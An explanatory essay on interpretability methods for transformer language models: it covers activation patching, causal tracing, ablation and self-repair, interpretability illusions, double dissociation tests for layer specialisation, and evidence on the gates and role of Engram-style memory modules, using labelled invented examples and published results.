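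Experiments on attention heads suggest that the direction of patching matters relatively little for agreement pairs. In GPT-2 small, denoising and noising ranked heads almost identically when the prompts differed in one singular or plural word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell to 0.51 on sentences about two people when the second prompt replaced all the names. One head in that task had an effect of 2.58 under denoising but only 0.29 under noising.

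### What happens in later layers

Overwriting a gate value in layer 4 changes the input to layers 5 and 6, which then compute new gates and new content. Researchers need to report whether they let these layers recompute, because the results answer different questions.

| Later layers after patching layer 4's output (invented numbers) | Change in LD |
|---|---|
| Everything recomputes | 2.70 |
| Gates frozen, the rest recomputes | 2.50 |
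| Everything frozen | 2.37 |

The last row shows the direct effect. By this calculation, 0.20 of the total passes through later gates and 0.13 through everything else in those layers. Frozen gates should keep their values from the destination run, because setting them to their source values would be a second patch.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for isolating a scaling path. Because of the final normalisation, a component can change every logit just by making the residual stream longer. Stolfo and colleagues looked for this effect among hidden units in the last feed-forward block. They replaced each unit's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value, so that only the direct path remained.

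Freezing the LayerNorm divisor made no significant difference for 100 random units in GPT-2 Small. For six units with large output weights, called entropy neurons, it removed much of their effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect came through the direct path. These units write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero. They lengthen the residual stream without favouring any token, so LayerNorm scales all the logits down, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group in LLaMA2 7B.

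Freezing a scale works the same way in patching as in this ablation. If a block's contribution raised the divisor by 10%, it would reduce a logit difference of 3.00 to 2.73, even if its projection onto the logit-difference direction were zero. Patching is easiest in the last layer because there are no later blocks for it to affect. A patch in layer 4 may also change the gates and attention weights in two later layers.

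### Choosing the metric

The logit difference is usually the best metric because contributions to it approximately add, unlike changes in probability. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, patching layer 4's output into the singular run would raise the probability of "are" from 5% to 35%. Adding the same 2.37 to a logit difference of 3.00 would raise it only from 95% to 99.5%. Accuracy is coarser still. The patch wouldn't change it, because the logit difference in the singular run would still favor "is" at −0.63.

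Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also miss harmful components. One head in GPT-2 small works against the correct name, but the altered prompt had already lowered that name's average probability to 0.03. The probability could hardly fall further, so the head's effect showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. The destination run often strongly prefers the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model moves the logit difference towards zero and looks like a partial restoration. In the constructed example, closing layer 4's gate in the singular run would move the logit difference from −3.00 to −1.83, or 19.5% of the gap, without adding any information about plurals. Reporting the logits for "are" and "is" separately helps expose this. Another control is to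 patch from a different singular prompt, such as "The lock to the cabinet". If that also raises the logit difference, the effect isn't specific to number.

### From a map of values to a map of effects

Patching each layer and token in turn produces a heatmap with the same axes as a gate heatmap, but each cell shows how much a patch there changes the model's output. In the constructed example, the cell for layer 4 at "cabinet" is bright in the heatmap of gate values and in the map of output patches, but nearly blank in the map of gate patches. The column for "The" is exactly blank in both patching maps, however high its gates are, because its values are the same for both prompts. With six layers and five tokens, mapping gate, content and output patches in both directions takes at most 180 extra runs.

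Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made maps of this kind well known. The model first completes a factual statement. In a second run, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens damages the prediction. A third run uses the same noisy input but restores one hidden state from the first run, and the later layers then run as usual. Each cell's colour shows the recovered probability, averaged over many statements. From these maps, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts at the subject's last token.

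*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes repeating the tracing with the feed-forward blocks' outputs fixed at their values from the damaged run, so restoring a state can't change them. Freezing later gates applies the same idea to a smaller part of the block.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) comes closest to a causal map of gates. It patched the output of the gating branch in the layers of Mamba, a language model without attention, as a separate state. Patching this output had more effect in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token than near the end of the prompt, but the effects were very weak. Patching the residual stream had strong effects in both places.

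Causal maps also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, and compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise breaks parts of the model that a real prompt would leave working. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, and restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered only about half of the logit difference. The same patch recovered all of it when the names were replaced instead. On some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, so they don't claim that noise always exaggerates.

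The choice of metric affected which tokens stood out. This table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens, with five neighbouring feed-forward blocks patched together.

| How the second prompt differs | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With another subject and probability, the last token dominates. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total.

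Patching several layers at once also sharpens the peaks in a heatmap. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may jointly do something that none does alone, so the colour shows the effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre. In a six-layer model, a five-layer window would cover nearly all the layers, and patching each layer separately takes little compute.

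### When a patch gives the right answer by another route

Patching only the gate combines one input's gate with another input's content, a combination the model may never produce itself. Suppose one input has gate g = 0.9 and content u = 1, and another has g = 0.1 and u = 9. The block adds g × u = 0.9 in both cases, so patching its output changes nothing. Copying the higher gate into the second run, however, raises the block's contribution to 8.1. This makes the gate difference look important, even though the differences in gate and content cancel in ordinary runs.

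Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing single coordinates eventually creates unnatural combinations for almost any shape of the model's normal range. If the normal states fill a circle, for example, combining the horizontal position of one point on its edge with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the circle. They also found that three common methods produce such departures in real models. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use and the output still confirms the hypothesis.

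Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network in which a patch can produce the expected output without changing the unit that carries the signal. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so the network returns x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. This matches the output of replacing the signal, but the patch worked by turning on the second unit, which is always 0 in normal runs.

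They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on sentences like Li and Janson's, where the model has to choose between two names. They used gradient descent to search the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward block for a direction that would reverse the effect of the names' order.

| Patched in layer 8's feed-forward block | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All hidden units | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
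| The learned direction without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% |

Copying the whole hidden vector made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The same risk applies to vector gates and SwiGLU gates when a researcher searches for a direction to copy instead of copying the whole gate. A scalar gate has no directions to search, but patching it can still produce the mismatch between gate and content described above.

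Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that useful representations often lie partly in directions that the next matrix ignores, so losing the effect when that part is removed proves little. In the three-unit network, they calculate that even the third unit, which isn't misleading, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test. That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length, whereas a standard patch along a direction would rescale it to length one. With rescaling, the third unit keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's general point.

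Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a single component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it takes several to change the answer. Their comparison with the whole hidden vector is more persuasive, because it doesn't rely on the disputed test. If the block normally passed on the order of the names, copying the whole vector should have had some effect in the expected direction.

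Nobody knows a real model's true mechanism, so it is hard to establish how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. One of the tasks was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet".

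On a pronoun task, measuring how far a patched vector lay from the nearest normal vectors did worse than chance at identifying patches that had succeeded through a planted pathway. A check on later layers did better. Liu and Chen forced each later hidden unit back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

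They then applied the check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for agreement, but only for a search that deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Copying recorded values is therefore probably safer than patching along optimised directions, although the check would miss pathways that stay in range. A similar check for a gate patch in a small model is to record each later gate's range over ordinary text, then test whether the patch still has its effect when those gates are kept within their ranges.

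## Deciding whether a role belongs to a layer

Even if ablation and patching both show that a layer affects a prediction, the layer may have no function of its own. In the constructed example, closing layer 4's gate removes 40% of the model's preference for "are". But other layers might be able to supply the same preference, layer 4 might strengthen unrelated predictions just as much, or the ablation might have disrupted the later layers.

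### Redundant layers and self-repair

Ablation can also make a layer look less important than it is. Suppose another training run of the six-layer model gives these results on agreement sentences.

| Ablated (invented numbers) | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| Layer 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Together, the two layers account for nearly the whole preference, but their separate effects add up to 0.4. Someone who ablated one layer at a time would therefore conclude that neither layer matters much.

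This result has at least two possible explanations. Layers 3 and 4 might both always write the information that the subject is plural, with layer 6 needing only one copy. Or layer 4 might do little until layer 3 is missing, which would be self-repair. To find out which, the researcher can ablate layer 3 while freezing layer 4's output at its normal value. If layer 4 always writes a copy, the logit difference stays near 2.8. If layer 4 is only a backup, freezing it prevents it from compensating for layer 3, and most of the preference disappears.

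Six layers have only 64 on-off combinations, so a researcher can test all of them and report the joint effects directly. Averaging over the two orders of removal divides the credit between the two layers fairly, but it hides the fact that the model can do without either one if the other remains. Removing one layer has an effect of 0.2, and then removing the other has an effect of 2.6, so the average for each layer is 1.4.

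Self-repair also occurs in large models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that later attention layers often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families and found that the repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts and sometimes overshot.

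Some of it came from the final normalisation rather than a backup component. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. In the original constructed example, closing layer 4's gate leaves a logit difference of 1.80. If this also made the final residual stream 10% shorter, the logit difference would rise to 2.00, even though no other layer had changed its output.

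### Shared layers and shared functions

A layer can have several functions at once. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. In the second layer, two heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text (induction), and another helps match brackets. Other heads store common word sequences. The researchers checked these descriptions by ablating heads and reading the passages where the loss rose most. The two induction heads also differed, with one more involved in patterns of punctuation and symbols.

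A single gate on that layer's whole attention output would scale all eight heads together. Its heatmap row might be bright at closing brackets, but "the bracket layer" would be a poor description, because the bracket role belongs to one head and the layer also does induction.

Conversely, a model could handle agreement without the role belonging to any one layer. If each of six layers contributed 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.0, ablating any of them would have a real effect, and a small chance difference between the six effects could make one layer look special.

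### Damage that looks like a role

Some ablations harm one task far more than another and still exaggerate the component's role. *Does the Workspace Do the Work? (2026)* tested how a shared broadcast in its models affects answers to "composition" and "local" questions by replacing the broadcast. With each replacement method, the models answered 205 to 293 fewer of the 512 composition questions correctly. On local questions, zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct answers by at most 17.

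This is weaker evidence than it appears that the broadcast is specific to composition. In one model, setting the broadcast to zero cut the score from 332 to 117, but an ideal predictor using only the receiver's memory would have scored about 271. Missing information can't explain the gap of about 154 correct answers, so it must come from spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense.

The choice of replacement also changed how specific the effect appeared. Inserting a broadcast from another case reduced the number of correct answers on local questions by 8 to 76, a loss that a researcher using only zero ablation would have missed.

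### A test for specialisation

A better test uses at least two layers and two tasks. Ablating one layer should harm the first task more, and ablating the other should harm the second more. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and use it to compare patients with different brain injuries. If only one layer shows a difference, the more affected task might simply be more fragile.

Suppose the constructed model also has to choose between a closing bracket and a comma, and starts with a logit difference of 3.0 on both tasks.

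| Ablated (invented numbers) | Fall on agreement | Fall on brackets | Agreement minus brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.80 |
| Layer 4 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Layer 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Layer 4 has the largest effect in both columns and contains the bright cell, but it fails the test because it matters about equally to the two tasks. Layers 2 and 5 pass, with a double dissociation of 0.70 − (−0.80) = 1.50.

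Equal starting scores don't guarantee that the tasks are equally fragile. To check, the researcher can add random vectors of the same length to the residual stream at several layers. If performance collapses on agreement but not on brackets, the tasks need better matching. The researcher can also compare layers within each task. Layer 5 matters more than layer 2 for agreement, and the order is reversed for brackets. Rescaling either task's scores can't change those rankings.

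The researcher should choose the layers on one set of prompts, measure the effects on another, and then repeat the whole comparison over seeds. Suppose four training runs give dissociations of 1.5, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.6. The average is 1.15 and the t-value is about 3.6, just above the 3.2 needed for significance with four runs. But one run hardly shows the effect, and more prompts wouldn't change that. A pattern that moved between layers from run to run would again support only the claim that some layer specialises.

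Even a clear result doesn't establish exactly what the layer does. Layer 5 might compute the verb's number or just pass on something that layer 3 computed. It might handle only agreement, or any case where an earlier noun matters, and telling these apart would require more tasks. Testing whether the gate's variation matters, and not just the block, requires making the same table with each layer's gate fixed at its average.

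A failed test is also ambiguous, because redundancy between layers can mask their roles, as it did for layers 3 and 4 in the earlier table. The researcher should ablate pairs of layers before concluding that they have no specialised function.

### What layers do at different depths

How much a layer's number can mean depends on how transformers use their depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that processing happens in four stages, in which the model combines word pieces, builds features, assembles candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the output. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, the models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. The early layers were among the most sensitive to these changes.

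Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive layers refine an estimate of the same features instead of each computing a new kind of feature. They were writing about networks with skip connections in general, before transformers were common. On this view, removing one layer leaves a slightly worse estimate, so many layers should each contribute a little to the same tasks.

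In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped, reordered and parallelised the middle layers of pretrained transformers. Performance fell gradually, which suggests that the middle layers use similar representations and are partly interchangeable. But they aren't identical, since replacing them with copies of a single middle layer did much more damage than skipping them, and reordering them hurt performance more on mathematics and reasoning than on many other tasks.

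These views can be compatible, because a stage can cover many layers, and the layers within it can refine one estimate. If this is right, "the middle layers contribute to agreement" will often be easier to defend than "layer 4 handles agreement". Csordás and colleagues' work on depth gives some support to this. When they fitted linear maps between the residual streams of shallow and deep models, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that deeper models seem to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. They also found no evidence that models used greater depth to combine more intermediate results in multi-step questions.

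Most of this evidence comes from models with many more than six layers. A six-layer model has less room for interchangeable layers, so its individual layers might be more specialised.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 evaluations of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal vectors. The study probed eight places inside each layer of vision and language models. The best place to probe depended on the combination of layer and component, so a map with one value per layer would miss much of the pattern.

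The normalised input to the feed-forward block at 60% depth was a good fixed place to probe language models. On average, probing there recovered 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best place for each task. But that input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so a probe can succeed there even if the layer itself contributed nothing to the task.

### The best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer that causal tracing identifies as storing a fact is a good place to change that fact. They traced facts through GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and then edited feed-forward weights in different layers to make the model give a different answer.

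Hase and colleagues found almost no correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact improved the prediction very little. They tried several editing methods and several definitions of the editing problem, and found only a weak relationship, in one variant.

Causal tracing measures how much of the original answer returns, whereas editing changes the weights until the model produces a new one. An edit can succeed by overriding information that came from elsewhere. Similarly, raising layer 5's gate might correct a verb error caused by layer 2. This would make layer 5 a useful place to intervene, but it wouldn't show that layer 5 normally handles agreement.

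### Engram's heatmap and its removal test

Engram is a memory module for language models that comes with both a gate heatmap and an ablation. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced it in January 2026. At each token, the module uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up a stored vector e in a large table. It then computes a gate

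α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

and adds α·W_V e to the residual stream, after a small further adjustment. Here h is the token's current state, norm is RMSNorm, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The gate therefore depends on how well the stored vector fits the context.

The heatmap covers three English sentences and two Chinese ones. The gates are high at the ends of names and fixed phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". This makes sense, because the lookup can include the whole phrase only at its last token.

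The main model has modules in layers 2 and 15 and splits its residual stream into four branches, so it computes eight gates for every token. Cheng and colleagues explain in a footnote that not every branch had an interpretable pattern, and that they displayed the gates that best matched semantic patterns. This selection is reasonable for an illustration, but a few gates chosen from eight and shown on five sentences are weak evidence that the gates generally detect fixed phrases. They also can't support the conclusion that the module relieves the rest of the model of memorising these phrases, which is a claim about function.

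The removal test is much stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the memory's output in the trained model and measured how much of the model's original score remained.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 29% |
| PopQA | Facts about less well-known entities | 44% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 36% |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 44% |
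| GSM8K | School mathematics in English | 62% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 75% |
| DROP | Questions about a passage | 81% |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 93% |

The percentage of the original score that a model keeps understates the loss on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Comparing TriviaQA with DROP is fairer, since the model has to write its answers to both. The 27-billion-parameter Engram model normally scores 50.7 on TriviaQA and 59.0 on DROP. If the removal test used that model, its scores fell by about 36 points on TriviaQA and 11 on DROP, although the two benchmarks use different scoring rules.

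So the memory matters more to recalling facts than to answering questions about a text. But removing it hurt mathematics about as much as factual recall, which is hard to explain if the module only stores facts. Cheng and colleagues warn that removing the memory after training creates a mismatch that can add noise on complex tasks, so they concentrate on factual and reading tasks. The same mismatch could also explain some of the damage to factual recall.

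The test also removes both modules at once, so we can't use it to assign a role to layer 2 or layer 15 individually. It shows a dissociation in only one direction. Showing the other direction would require a component whose removal harms reading more than factual recall.

Whether a model "needs" Engram for facts depends on what the word means. They also trained a model with the same number of parameters but no Engram, using the freed parameters for extra feed-forward experts (blocks that each process only some of the tokens). It scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, only 1.9 points below the Engram model. So although the trained Engram model depends heavily on its memory for facts, a model without one learns to store nearly as many facts elsewhere. Engram's advantage was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9 against 50.9.

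Adding the memory also seems to move processing between layers. The representations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those around layer 12 of the model without Engram. Similar representations don't prove that the layers do the same thing, but they are another reason to be careful about assuming that layer 5 has the same role in different models.

Results from a later DeepSeek model also support the factual role. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that setting the memory tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. The answers stayed well formed but contained the wrong facts, which makes a general breakdown less likely, at least on these questions.

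### Whether the gate opens where memory helps

If the heatmap shows the memory's role, high gates should occur where the memory improves the prediction. The follow-up studies have mixed results, including on whether high gates mark common phrases.

Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, added Engram to a 12-layer GPT-2-style model. Overall, its gates were higher for frequent word sequences than for rare ones, but this varied by layer. In layer 2 the gates were always higher for frequent sequences, while in layer 6 they were higher for rare ones in every model with separate table entries for the most frequent sequences. Heatmaps of different layers could therefore suggest opposite roles.

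Chen and colleagues found the opposite overall pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where gates tended to be lower for frequent sequences in every layer and type of text they measured, although the correlation was sometimes close to zero. For example, in the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one branch's gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Lin's model trained on about 82 million tokens, so the difference might be due to scale, training or the design of the memory.

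Lin also grouped tokens by gate value and found the highest loss where the gates were highest.

| Gate value | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 3.94 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 3.90 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 3.94 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4.63 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5.28 |

Lin interprets this as a mismatch, in which the gate gives more weight to the memory where the model predicts badly. But a high loss doesn't mean that the memory is unhelpful. If the loss at a token would be 6.0 without the memory and is 5.3 with it, a high gate there is useful. If the loss at another token is 3.9 with or without the memory, a low gate there does no harm. The table compares different tokens, so it can't show whether the gate makes predictions worse or opens at difficult tokens.

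The direct test would close the gate for one token at a time, measure the change in loss at that token, and compare that change with the gate's original value. Closing one gate at a time keeps the earlier tokens unchanged, so the result wouldn't mix the memory's effects at different positions. No such test of Engram seems to have been published, though it would be easy to run on a model of Lin's size.

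The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' work on compressing the memory. They stored a coarse version of every table entry and read extra detail only for some lookups. In all 36 paired comparisons, choosing those lookups by their current gate preserved PopQA accuracy better than choosing them at random, by frequency or by the entry's expected gate. This shows that precision matters more where the gate is high. However, a high gate also amplifies errors in the stored vector, so the result doesn't establish that the original vector helped at each of those tokens.

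Their results also show that an average for each phrase isn't enough, because the gates can vary with context. One table entry for "a good" had a gate energy (the sum of the squared gates over the branches) of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" but 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason".

Gates can follow a familiar pattern even when their values are very low. *Lngram (2026)*, which describes a related memory module, includes a gate plot for two of Engram's example phrases. As expected, the gates peak at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and at "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales", but the peaks are only about 0.085 and 0.077. Such small gates could still matter if they multiply vectors with large norms.

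Giving a layer a memory module doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, trained two language models with an Engram-style memory, and in both models the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter memory changed the loss on new text by less than 0.001. This is an extreme case, and an optimiser bug affected the whole of training, so the result may not apply to other models.

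An image-generation experiment distinguishes whether a model needs a memory from whether the memory's gate needs to vary. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a transformer that generates images piece by piece. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

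| Gate during generation | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 115.09 |
| 0.10 everywhere | 4.49 |
| 0.25 everywhere | 4.52 |
| Learned, varies by token | 4.89 |
| 0.50 everywhere | 4.92 |
| 1 everywhere | 6.53 |

Closing the gate ruins the images, so the trained model depends on the module. But a constant gate of 0.10 does slightly better than the learned one, so varying the gate had no measurable benefit here.

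Learning the table's content also made little difference to image quality. When Wang and colleagues trained a new model with a fixed table of random noise, FID worsened by only 0.10. Yet replacing the learned table with random noise in the already trained model changed its predictions drastically. A trained model can depend on something that another model learns to do almost as well without, as in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of factual scores. These image results don't establish whether Engram retrieves facts in language models, but the same experiments would be worth running there.

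### An arithmetic layer in GPT-2

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, assign arithmetic to layer 8 of the 24-layer language model GPT-2 Medium. They looked for feed-forward neurons that were more active on arithmetic problems than on ordinary descriptions, then multiplied those neurons' outputs and measured the probability of the correct answer. They tried 2,016 settings for each of 12 tasks, combining every layer with seven neuron counts and twelve multipliers.

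Arithmetic improved most at layer 8 for easy, medium and hard problems. Logic peaked at layer 10, poetry at layer 21 and code at layer 22. The agreement between the three arithmetic tasks suggests the peak isn't an accident. But all three involve numbers, and the neurons were selected because they responded to arithmetic text, so they might respond to digits and raise the probability of many numbers, right or wrong. To test for arithmetic, the researchers would need to compare the correct answer with plausible wrong numbers, and add a task that involves numbers but no calculation, such as copying a number.

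The improvements are also small in absolute terms. The correct arithmetic answers started with probabilities between 0.003 and 0.026. Even if the study's largest relative gain, 70.3%, applied to the highest of these, the probability would rise only to 0.044.

Relative gains also make the tasks hard to compare. If amplification added 0.25 to the correct token's logit in every task, a probability of 0.01 would rise by 28%, but one of 0.50 by only 12%. Arithmetic had very low starting probabilities and code had probabilities between 0.32 and 0.51, so the same intervention could look much more effective for arithmetic. This also explains part of the study's main finding, that amplification helps most when the model starts with low confidence.

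The evidence for specificity is inconsistent. In the section on layer roles, Akhtar and colleagues write that the same intervention at layer 8 has almost no effect on poetry or code, and they take this as confirmation that the layer specialises in arithmetic. In the next section, amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowers poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points. The two results may come from different neurons or measures, but the drop in fluency means the effect of amplifying these neurons isn't specific to arithmetic. Amplifying the poetry neurons in layer 21, by contrast, has no meaningful effect on arithmetic.

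The researchers attribute this asymmetry to layer order, since a change in layer 8 affects everything after it. This is plausible, but it also means an early layer can influence many tasks without specialising in any. Amplification shows that stronger signals from these neurons can change the answer. To show that the model normally relies on them for arithmetic, the researchers would have to ablate them, compare the damage with the effect of ablating equally active neurons in other layers, and include a task of similar difficulty that depends on a different layer.
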